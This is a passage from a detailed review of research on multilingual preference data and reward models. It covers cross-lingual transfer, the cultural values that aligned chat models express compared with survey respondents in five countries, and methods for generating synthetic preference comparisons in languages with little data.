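The evidence for transfer is good when a reward model must choose the more correct, better reasoned or plainly safer of two answers in the same widely written language. For these qualities, a developer can probably start with English comparisons and a strong multilingual base model. The evidence is mixed for everyday chat. Hong and colleagues reported poor results in Chinese, but newer judges do much better on translated tests.

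Scores from different languages clearly can't be put on one scale without a correction. Local knowledge and literary taste vary so much between evaluators that a developer has to test them directly. Neither natural phrasing nor politeness has been shown to transfer, and none of these experiments isolates the choice between formal and informal address. A reward model could therefore do well on every benchmark here and still prefer an answer that addresses a Korean user's grandmother too informally.

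The tests also leave out many of the languages with the least preference data. M-RewardBench covers Czech, Greek and Hebrew, but not Tamil, Bengali, Swahili or Hausa. If transfer depends on what a base model learned in pretraining, it should be weakest in languages with little training text, so good results in Czech are weak evidence of good results in Hausa.

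## Whose norms do aligned models express, and is preference data the cause?

A reward model trained in English can often tell which of two Spanish answers is more accurate. But some questions, such as whether a young adult with a first job should leave their parents' home, depend partly on how someone weighs family ties against independence. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about everyday requests to a chatbot and compared their choices with the answers of 21 chat models. The models mostly leaned the same way, while people's choices varied widely. Preference data is a plausible cause because a few countries supply most of it, but several other parts of training could produce the same lean.

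### What people in five countries chose

The survey used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running poll that asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, family and politics. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that these dimensions explain much of the difference between countries' answers.

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** People at the traditional end stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. People at the secular-rational end give these less weight and rely more on reason and individual choice.
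- **Survival versus self-expression values.** People at the survival end put economic and physical security first and tend to trust outsiders less. People at the self-expression end care more about autonomy, tolerance, the environment and having a say in decisions.

Advice to stay at home out of respect for one's parents would be traditional, and advice to stay because rent would use up one's savings would be closer to the survival end. Advice to move out for independence would be self-expressive.

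The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the population by age, gender, education and region. Zhang and colleagues prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or for help talking to one's mother. Each prompt came with four short answers written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers picked the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. About 70% of the prompts used the two World Values Survey dimensions, and the rest concerned individualism or gender roles. Each participant picked a favourite answer to each of 20 prompts.

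A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one 0. The researchers then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. The results were similar across the five countries. In each, the averages peaked near the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The dimensions separate countries well on questions about God or abortion, but explained little of the difference between countries on these prompts. The choice of prompts may have contributed, since the team avoided political subjects and dropped a few prompts that didn't transfer culturally, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance test.

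Chance probably accounts for part of the variation between people. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the prompts were evenly split. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default answer, which made up 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. A typical American's score on one dimension is therefore based on about three choices. If people picked at random among the other three answers, their averages over three choices would be scattered widely around the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation is probably real, though. In an earlier, smaller study, about 200 people per country judged sets of answers and wrote their own preferred ones, and these two dimensions stood out as dividing them.

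Leaving out the default answer is reasonable because it was usually secular or self-expressive, so including it gives that side two of the four options. With the default included, people's scores shift toward self-expression, but many people still lean toward survival values, and the split between traditional and secular values stays fairly even. However, about half of all choices went to the default, twice the share expected from random picking. People may be happier with what models already write than the main analysis implies, although some may have picked the default for its style.

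### Twenty-one models in one corner

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer from the survey. On the hand-picked survey answers, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels 80 to 84% of the time for traditional versus secular values and 88 to 91% for survival versus self-expression.

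In English, almost every model's average was both secular and self-expressive. The researchers took the lowest model average on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models. The 41% includes people far more secular than every model, so it doesn't measure how many people the models would satisfy.

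The contrast between varied people and uniform models is probably smaller than it looks. A model's average covers about 20 prompts per dimension, while a person's covers only three to five, so chance spreads people's averages more. The judge could also hardly ever declare a tie, so an answer slightly more secular than the balanced one scored 1, the same as an outright secular one. Neither problem would make 21 models lean in the same direction, although the scoring could make a slight lean look strong. A biased judge could create a shared lean, and the researchers had tested the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4o, on short answers chosen to be clearly distinct.

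The ratings varied by language, which suggests that the judge wasn't just rating every answer as secular. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models mostly stayed in the same corner but were more scattered. In Hindi some of them gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. When asked for an introduction to a paper on why Wikipedia matters, the small Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access to knowledge, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. This example is weak evidence of different values, because a small model may just write more plainly in a language it handles less well. Still, someone who speaks both Hindi and English could get noticeably different advice from the same model by switching languages.

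### Annotators can't choose an answer that no model offers

This uniformity affects preference data because annotators usually compare model-written answers. Suppose four answers to the question about the parents' home all recommend renting a room, in different words. An annotator who thinks the young person should stay can only pick the best-phrased recommendation to leave. The dataset then records a preference about wording, which its users may mistake for a preference about family life.

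Zhang and colleagues found that when a model generated four answers independently, the set contained no traditional answer, or no survival-oriented one, in 60 to 80% of cases. The averages in their results imply shares of 85% for traditional answers and 70% for survival-oriented ones. Hiring annotators in more countries would not solve this, because they would still be choosing among the same answers.

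The proposed fix is to have one model write all four answers at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values. This is called negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o agreed to chat in all four of its independent answers and asked what was on the user's mind. In its deliberately varied set, it steered the user back to the task in one answer and defended taking a break in another. Across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

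The team also tested whether more varied answers would help a model learn a given set of values. They used the prompts from PRISM, the 2024 dataset described earlier, with three sources of answers. GPT-4o chose the answer closest to one of the four values. After models were trained on those choices, GPT-4o compared each one's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B beat its original version after DPO, with 50% meaning no change.

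| Value to be learned | Four independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Four deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The varied answers clearly helped, and drawing answers from 21 models was no substitute. But when the team showed Llama 3.1 8B ten examples of survival-oriented choices instead of training it, the varied answers gave a win rate of 42.8%, below the 49.4% from PRISM's original answers. Using the same judge for labelling and testing was reasonable, because the aim was to see whether a model could learn a consistent preference at all. However, the experiment covers only two dimensions, and a model asked for "diverse values" may produce its own stereotype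 of them.

Meta used this method to generate the answers in Community Alignment, with a default Llama answer as the fourth option in each conversation's first turn. Developers could also search older data for pairs of answers that already differ in values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses a language model to label pairs from six datasets, including HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, by 66 values. For each value, the model estimates the probability that a judge who holds it would prefer each answer or neither. Developers could use such labels to see how much of a dataset concerns values.

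### Models before and after training

If annotators' norms shape a model, its answers should move toward those norms during preference training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was among the first papers to test this across countries. It took 245 questions from international opinion surveys that people in seven countries had answered, and compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The next table shows how much closer Meta's Llama 2 7B was to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries, before and after Meta turned it into a chat model. A negative number means the model was closer to opinion in the other country.

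| Country compared with the United States | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | +0.3 points | +4.5 points |
| China | +1.4 points | +3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | +3.5 points |

The other chat models showed similar trends. All agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before the additional training and more with Americans afterwards. They did not shift significantly relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia.

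These results are weak evidence about annotators, though they are often read that way. Three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's judgments instead of people's. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human comparisons, and Meta has not released the version trained on written demonstrations but not yet on preferences, so Ryan and colleagues couldn't tell which stage had changed its results. The models were also small and date from 2023. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work in which models' survey answers often didn't match what they wrote in ordinary conversation.

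A second experiment in the same study is more direct evidence about reward models. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had a reward model called Starling score answers naming different countries. For the countries that Gallup had asked Americans about in 2017, Starling's ranking correlated with the Americans' ranking at 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the chat model trained with Starling didn't reproduce this ranking. Its ranking stayed close to those of other models built on the same base, Mistral 7B. The researchers suggest that the training prompts rarely included such questions, so training with the reward model didn't change the answers.

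Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the two stages separately in *Value Drifts*. They trained small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and repeatedly asked them about subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on demonstrations had a large effect. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset. Of the examples on related subjects, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

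Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the preference training that followed changed these stances little or not at all. That was true in many of their tests, but some of the changes with UltraFeedback, the dataset labelled by GPT-4, were substantial. On climate change, the supportive share rose by 20 points with the reinforcement learning algorithm typical of RLHF and by 27 points with SimPO (a relative of DPO), but by only one point with DPO itself.

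The researchers attribute the small changes to the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which usually take much the same position and differ in length, tone or style. This fits the finding about missing answers. To test the explanation, they had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When training favoured the supportive answers, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. Reinforcement learning still had almost no effect, probably because it penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Preference data can therefore change a model's position a great deal if the answers differ in position and the training method allows the change.

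Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to act as an assistant, shifts more recent models in different directions. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave base models and their instruction-tuned versions situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference. In one, a dinner guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but custom is to wait for the host. Tuning made Llama much more likely to favor the personal preference, and Qwen slightly more likely. DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to favor the custom. Qwen and DeepSeek both come from Chinese developers, so the developer's country doesn't predict the direction. The comparison covers all of instruction tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference data, but it is evidence against the idea that this training always makes models more individualistic.

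### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment that holds the preference data fixed gives better evidence about pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model from each base model. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

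Across 54 versions of the questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Larger datasets reduced it further. It took around 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma, and that many still did not close the gap between Qwen and either of them. Another team's two reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

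For comparison, Community Alignment averages about 38,000 comparisons per non-English language. A developer who hopes that French or Hindi annotators will override what a model learned in pretraining may need considerably more. But the 100,000 figure comes from general-purpose data, and comparisons between responses chosen to differ on the relevant value would probably work faster, as they did for Bhatia and colleagues. One-word answers to English questions are also a narrow test. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so national culture alone can't explain the difference between them.

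Earlier preference training may also make later correction harder. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.2 1B as it processed PRISM's chosen and rejected answers, grouped by the annotators' location and age. In the pretrained model, chosen and rejected answers formed distinct clusters. In the version already trained on other preferences, the clusters were much closer together or indistinguishable. If that holds for larger models, a community adapting a finished chat model to its own preferences could need more data than one starting from the pretrained version.

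Far fewer experiments change only the annotators. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) comes close to this design. It trains a separate model with DPO on each demographic group's ratings, using the same number of ratings per group so that the amount of data can't explain a difference. It then measures how toxic and how emotionally aware the models' answers are. We can learn something about tone from these measures, but much less about the advice models give on family obligations.

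*CARE* (2025) trains models on human judgments of culture-specific answers in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, and compares them with models trained on translated English preference data. The comparison is useful to a developer deciding which data to buy, but it can't isolate the annotators' influence, because the questions and answers also differ between the two datasets.

A clean experiment would train identical copies of one model on preference data that differed only in the annotators' country or language. The prompts, candidate answers, guidelines and number of comparisons would stay the same. As a control, it would also train two models on random halves of one country's annotators to measure how much models differ by chance. Community Alignment could supply part of the data. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, and translators put a shared list of 1,146 English prompts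 into the other languages. Until someone runs such an experiment on advice and values, any estimate of how much of a model's norms comes from its annotators will be a guess.

### Guidelines and written principles

Annotators don't always record their own norms. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors for agreement with its researchers, while Meta told Community Alignment's annotators to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Two datasets with the same annotators could therefore express quite different norms, and a table of the annotators' nationalities would not show the difference.

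Developers also write principles that can shape a model through AI feedback, without human annotators. Chalkidis found that the developers of all six model families in his survey define alignment in terms of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. He argues that they have barely moved beyond a framework Anthropic researchers published in 2021. The developers' documents often don't make clear who chose these goals, and rarely explain which should take priority when they conflict.

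Such shared goals could help explain why 21 models from different companies cluster together. But "harmlessness" doesn't specify whether encouraging someone to leave home does more harm than encouraging them to stay. That judgment has to come from annotators, guidelines or the model's existing tendencies.

More detailed principles leave less to fill in. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should behave and why, and an early version drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI organised the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under this revision, a model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and treat their instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they value. A commitment to individual agency seems closer to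 self-expression values than to traditional ones. A user who asks for advice based on religious duty should still be able to get it, so the commitment may matter most when users don't specify which values the advice should follow.

These causes also mix. When Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama on WildChat, it learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which OpenAI's demonstrations, annotators and guidelines had already shaped. One company's decisions can therefore spread to another company's model through ordinary training text. The evidence is strongest for pretraining and demonstrations, where researchers have changed one factor and seen the model's values change. The evidence for human annotators is mostly indirect. The effect of written principles is hard to assess from outside because developers seldom release two versions of a model that differ only in those principles.

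### Language is a poor stand-in for culture

People who share a language can live in countries with different norms, a distinction this discussion has so far blurred. Community Alignment's Portuguese comparisons come from Brazil, so they don't represent people in Portugal, Angola or Mozambique. Its French comparisons come from France, although French is also widely spoken in West and Central Africa. Adding comparisons like these could improve a model's grammar for all speakers of a language while teaching it the norms of one country.

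One country can also appear under several languages. In India, about half of the survey participants chose to see the prompts in Hindi and half in English. When Meta collected Community Alignment, it assigned each Indian annotator to whichever language they were more proficient in. About 26% of these annotators described themselves as Dravidian, a group that includes most speakers of Tamil and Telugu, and many of them presumably worked in English. So some of the English comparisons probably record Tamil speakers' judgments, even though the dataset contains no Tamil.

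Annotators can also differ from other people in their country. About 82% of the Indian annotators had completed post-secondary education, and 69% were men. Meta built a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education, partly because all the instructions were in English. Even where their data is labelled Hindi, these annotators can't be assumed to be typical of the hundreds of millions of people who speak the language.

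Even a perfect sample would leave the question of how much a country's average reveals about one person. The total variation in people's preferences is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within countries + variance between countries' averages

In a hypothetical example, two equally large countries have average scores of 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from traditional to secular, and the standard deviation within each country is 0.2. The variance within countries is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance between them is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the difference between the countries accounts for only 6% of the total variance. A randomly chosen person from the more secular country would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other 64% of the time. A model that inferred a user's values from their nationality would therefore do only slightly better than chance.

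The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests something like this for everyday prompts, although random choices inflate the variation within countries. Borah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people in five countries to judge situations in which a custom conflicts with a personal preference. People agreed with each other least when judging their own culture. This may be because outsiders know only the custom, while people who live with it have seen many exceptions.

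Models also seem to rely on the rule. Changing the country in a scenario altered the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. They favored personal preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and custom more often in Asia and the Middle East. A user in Seoul who wants to break with a custom could therefore get less support than a user in Chicago with the same wish. Borah and colleagues caution that these regional differences in the models' choices aren't evidence about the countries themselves.

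### Should a model follow shared norms or local ones?

People who favour shared norms can point to the similarity of the five countries in the survey. If most disagreement is within countries, a separate set of values for each language would misrepresent many of its speakers. It could also favour whoever already has the most influence over local custom. A young woman who asks in Hindi whether she may refuse an arranged marriage shouldn't get worse advice because a majority of Hindi annotators would disapprove. Safety is another reason for common standards, since instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous in Ukrainian as in English. Bilingual people can also reasonably expect a model to keep the same principles when they switch languages.

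The opposing case starts with users, who have to live with the consequences of a model's advice. Someone visiting a home in Afghanistan or a sauna in Finland needs to know what the hosts expect, and advice based on American habits could cause real offence. Norms that look universal may also be only the ones that developers share. People in the United States picked Llama's default answer 61% of the time and people in India only 35%, which suggests that the default suits some populations better than others. Arena votes that reverse between languages also suggest this, although they reflect writing quality as well as values.

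A model can avoid much of this conflict by explaining a local norm without enforcing it. For the question about the parents' home, it could mention that many families expect an unmarried child to stay, say what moving out would cost, and ask what matters most to the user. This works less well for someone who wants a quick answer, and it won't settle cases in which a local norm harms another person. Limits shared across cultures seem right for those cases, while etiquette and family life leave more room for local knowledge and personal choice.

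To do this well, models would need to estimate accurately how much people disagree. Borah and colleagues found that models could often match the majority's choice in the study's scenarios, but were poor at predicting how people's answers divided or how uncertain they were. The best correlation was only 0.24.

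## Can synthetic data fill the gaps?

A developer with no Tamil comparisons can produce thousands without hiring a Tamil speaker. Software translates the prompts, one language model writes the answers, and another picks the better one. These comparisons, called synthetic data, should cost far less than the roughly $54,000 estimated earlier for 10,000 human comparisons in Tamil. Even teams building a model for a particular language community use synthetic data. *AMALIA-VL* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese that handles images and text. Its developers found no suitable public preference data, so they relied heavily on automatic labels.

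### Four recipes

The simplest method is to machine-translate the prompt and both answers from an existing English comparison and keep the original verdict. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) did this with 3,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, using OpenAI's gpt-5-chat to translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. GPT-4 had supplied UltraFeedback's verdicts, so no person judged these comparisons in any language. Translating HH-RLHF would preserve human verdicts, but they would come from people who had read the answers in English.

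A developer can also take prompts in Tamil, either translated or written by users, generate several answers to each with language models, and rank the answers with a reward model or LLM judge. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, used this method on 2,714 prompts that people had written in 62 languages, with GPT-4 as the judge. The rankings reflect human judgment only through the data used to train the reward model or LLM judge.

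Another method pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's answer or with a translation. The stronger model's answer usually wins, so the preference label largely reflects which system wrote the answer. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) uses comparisons built this way.

The last method uses corrected machine translations, as *CAPO* does. In one German example, the software left the English word "turncoat" untranslated, and a human editor replaced it with "Verräter".

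| Recipe | Who writes the answers | Who decides which is better | What a speaker of the target language contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate English comparisons | Models or people, in English | Whoever judged the English originals | Nothing |
| Generate and rank | One or more models | Reward model or LLM judge | Nothing |
| Pair strong with weak or translated | Two models of different ability | Usually the pairing itself | Nothing |
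| Correct machine translations | Translation software, then an editor | The editor | A judgment about wording |

An editor's correction is the only direct human judgment in the target language here, and it concerns only translation.

### The 23-language experiment

Dang and colleagues at Cohere machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into 22 other languages. Two of the company's models answered each prompt. Command, which works mainly in English, answered in English, and software translated its answer. Command R+, which was trained for many languages, answered directly in the language of the prompt. Cohere's own reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time.

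The researchers wanted this outcome because they hoped to steer the model away from "translationese", the slightly unnatural phrasing of translated text. But the two answers also came from different models, so the 91% doesn't isolate the effect of translation. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) paired translations of UltraFeedback's preferred answers with new ones from Command R+, and GPT-4 chose the new answers only 56% of the time overall. The two studies used different judges and prompts, but this result suggests that a good answer can often remain good when translated.

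Dang and colleagues used their comparisons to train Aya 23 8B, an open Cohere model. They tried DPO and a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward model scores new answers throughout training. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with the original's on 200 prompts per language. Ties were allowed, so a model can improve on the original with a win rate below 50%. The table gives averages across all 23 languages.

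| Training comparisons | DPO: wins / losses | Reinforcement learning: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 43.3% / 40.6% | 46.4% / 38.9% |
| 50,000 in five languages | 43.8% / 39.1% | 54.4% / 35.8% |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 47.0% / 37.1% | 54.0% / 38.0% |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 50.2% / 39.0% | 53.4% / 37.0% |

Training on English alone helped other languages a little. With reinforcement learning, wins exceeded losses by about seven points in the 22 languages missing from the training data. Adding Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, while keeping the total at 50,000 training examples, raised that margin to 19 points in the 18 languages still missing. Training on all 23 languages brought no further gain on these prompts, although it raised the win rate on a separate summarisation test from 65.1% to 70.7%.

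No speaker of the five languages judged the answers, so the result doesn't show that comparisons in those languages contain preferences that English ones lack. A simpler explanation is that the English comparisons contained no translated answers, because Command had written its answers in English. Only the multilingual data could therefore teach the model to avoid sounding like a translation. Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and doing so would require multilingual pairs without translated answers.

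They also report that English benefited. A model trained with reinforcement learning on 23 languages won 53.0% of English comparisons, against 47.5% for one trained on English alone. With 200 prompts, that difference could easily be chance, and with DPO the English win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5%. The best trained model beat Meta's Llama 3 8B in 72.4% of comparisons, but the original Aya model had already won 66.6%.

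The test prompts came from a set whose creators had avoided cultural and geographic references. This makes languages easier to compare, but the experiment can't show whether the trained model gives Turkish families more suitable advice than before.

### Ranking a model's own answers

*CroCo* removes the need for a second model to write answers. The model being trained writes 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model whose preference data was entirely English scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the one with a score closest to

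μ − 2σ

where μ is the average score of the 64 answers and σ is their standard deviation. If the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.5, for example, the rejected answer is the one closest to 0. Earlier work in English had found that this produced better training pairs than taking the lowest-scoring answer.

*CroCo* used 20,000 English prompts and their machine translations into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. It trained two models with DPO, EuroLLM-9B and a three-billion-parameter Aya model. On tests with fixed answers, such as reading comprehension, training on all seven languages together changed EuroLLM's results by −1.3 points (Italian) to +1.2 points (German), and the Aya model's by at most 0.6 points. But training the Aya model to directly imitate translated answers lowered its results by 3.8 to 11.3 points. For these abilities, then, the main benefit of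 *CroCo*'s method is avoiding the damage that ordinary training on translated answers can do.

The gains on open-ended prompts look larger, but they depend on the judge. Both LLM judges preferred the trained EuroLLM to the original in all seven languages. For the Aya model they disagreed, as these win rates show:

| Language | Judge: Qwen3.6 | Judge: Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 66.3% | 53.7% |
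| Danish | 61.0% | 49.3% |
| English | 55.5% | 47.4% |

Qwen3.6 is the more accurate judge on M-RewardBench, which is a reason to trust it more. However, the reward model that picked the training answers was also built on a Qwen model, so both may favor answers that other judges, or Danish speakers, would not.

*CroCo* also tested prompts and answers in different languages. Results were best when the prompt was in the same language as the chosen answer. Using the rejected answer's language, or picking one at random, made results worse in most languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. One plausible reason is that these pairs reward the model for replying in the wrong language.

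Translating the prompts seems to matter less. EuroLLM gained an average of 0.9 points in the six non-English languages when trained on prompts in each language, and 0.4 when trained on English prompts. But excluding Italian, the English prompts did slightly better.

An LLM judge's rankings can also be unstable. Devine had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers to each prompt five times, changing only the order in which it received and wrote about them. Only 8.4% of top-ranked answers came top every time. Some of that instability is harmless, since several answers to an easy question can be equally good. Training on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings matched or beat training on all of them in five of six languages. But consistency is a poor guide to local preferences, because a judge that always favours moving out would pass this filter.

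### Corrected translations

*CAPO* trained Llama 3.1 8B on just 100 corrected translations for each of eight languages. GPT-4-Turbo then rated the model's answers to general prompts from 1 to 10. The average score rose from 7.03 to 7.40. Scores rose in six of the seven languages tested and fell in German.

This result reflects *CAPO*'s training formula, which gives comparisons different weights, more than the value of corrections as data. Ordinary DPO on the same 800 comparisons raised the average only to 7.09. Some of the corrections also contain no information. One of the paper's German examples has identical preferred and rejected sentences, presumably because the editor found nothing to change.

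Corrections are still attractive because translation companies produce them as part of their normal work. A developer could collect many in Turkish or Ukrainian without designing a new annotation project.

### Stretching a few human labels

Two methods from 2026 start with a few hundred comparisons in the hope of getting the benefit of many thousands. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, train a model on several well-supplied languages so that it can adapt quickly to another. They look for the starting weights ω that minimise the average, over the training languages ℓ, of

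L_ℓ(ω − α∇L_ℓ(ω))

Here L_ℓ is the penalty on comparisons in language ℓ, ∇L_ℓ(ω) is its gradient, and α is the size of a training step. The expression in brackets is the model after one step of training on that language. This method optimizes the weights to work well after a little more training, whereas ordinary training on pooled data optimizes them to work well on average without it.

With only 100 comparisons in the target language, the method improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the alternatives. The advantage shrinks with more data. With 40,000 comparisons, ordinary pooled training did better for BLOOM 7.1B, the larger of the two models, in all three languages tested.

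The experiment probably makes adaptation look easier than it would be with real communities. Most of its data came from Okapi, a 2023 collection in 26 languages. According to Dang and colleagues, the models' answers in Okapi were translated back into English and ranked by ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore judged both the 100 scarce comparisons and the plentiful ones. Lin and colleagues found that training first on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi prepared a model for French about as well as training first on Romance languages. That is encouraging for grammar and general helpfulness, but if Hindi and French speakers had made the judgments themselves, the model would also have had to learn where they disagree.

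*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* starts with up to 500 comparisons from the target group and records a language model's internal activity as the model processes each chosen and rejected answer. A simple classifier, called a linear probe, learns to tell the two kinds of activity apart. The probe then labels up to 50,000 more pairs of answers, and the developer trains on those labels.

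On HH-RLHF, this beat training directly on the same 500 human labels for four of five models. The probe agreed with the human labels only about 60% of the time, so it may seem surprising that it helped at all. A rough calculation shows why. If a share p of the labels is right and the mistakes are random, then n labels carry about as much information as

n × (2p − 1)²

correct ones. With 50,000 labels and p at 0.6, that is 50,000 × 0.04, or 2,000. The measured result is close to this. Training directly on human labels caught up with the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of them.

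These training tests used English data. The only multilingual evidence on preferences is a check on OpenAssistant's second dataset, where probes predicted people's choices 65 to 69% of the time in seven languages. All seven, including German, Chinese and Japanese, have plenty of text. Probes also did well in most of the African languages tested, but there they predicted the sentiment of tweets, not which answer people preferred. A preference test in Hausa or Tamil would be much more informative.

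### Local examples with generated preferences

People can also contribute by choosing the topics of the comparisons. Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts each and label every one as "global" or "local". A question about how to kill oneself with detergent capsules is global. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao, an indigenous people, should not go to school is local, because recognising the harm requires some knowledge of the Philippines.

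The researchers took 100 of these prompts per language, half of them local, and had Command R+ write variations. Two models answered each prompt in the expanded set, and GPT-4 chose the better answer, so the preferences came from a model even though native speakers had supplied the situations. The researchers mixed the resulting comparisons with general ones and trained a model for six of the languages.

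According to GPT-4's judgments, training cut harmful answers to the native speakers' local prompts by 60% and to their global prompts by 64%. In French, however, local harms increased even though total harm fell. Using only local examples for the safety part of the data worked best, leaving 7.6% of answers to local prompts harmful, compared with 10.7% after training on global examples. It also worked better on the global prompts. A small number of well-chosen local prompts therefore seems valuable even when a model does the judging.

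Native speakers then checked a sample of the answers, and their ratings were much less favourable:

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| After training on demonstrations and then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% |

Both columns show a large improvement, so the training clearly helped. But the native speakers found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did in each case. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the overall agreement between GPT-4 and the native speakers as high, although the two agreed on only 66.8% of the untrained model's answers. If GPT-4 overlooks half of what local people consider harmful, some of the answers it chose for training were probably harmful too.

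### Do synthetic comparisons export English preferences?

Critics of synthetic data object that a judge trained on English preferences will apply them to every language. The calculation about noisy labels assumed random mistakes, which mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but a judge's cultural biases skew its labels in the same direction each time.

In the earlier hypothetical question about leaving the parents' home, 60% of English speakers but only 20% of the other group preferred the advice to move out. A reward model trained on the English choices scores that advice slightly higher. When it ranks answers in the other language, the higher score always wins, so a 60 to 40 split becomes unanimous. If the developer generates 10,000 such comparisons and adds the 100 real ones from that language, the advice to move out wins 10,020 of 10,100, or 99%, even though four out of five speakers of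 that language would reject it.

The label propagation paper has some evidence that LLM judges reproduce other models' preferences better than people's. Qwen3 14B matched 89.9% of the labels in Nectar and 71.2% in UltraFeedback, both labelled by GPT-4. On HH-RLHF, which people labelled, it matched 47.2%, no better than guessing. Human annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF's labels, but that noise alone would not bring a good judge down to chance. All three datasets are in English, so language can't explain the gap.

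Defenders of synthetic data can reply that many qualities of an answer, such as the correctness of a sum, need little local judgment. Fluency may not need a local judge either, according to the best human evidence in this literature. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had learned Norwegian from a large amount of native text. They trained it briefly on 1,000 English demonstrations so that it would answer requests, then used reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts. An LLM judge scored the model's own answers for qualities such as correctness and safety, and the model never trained on translated answers.

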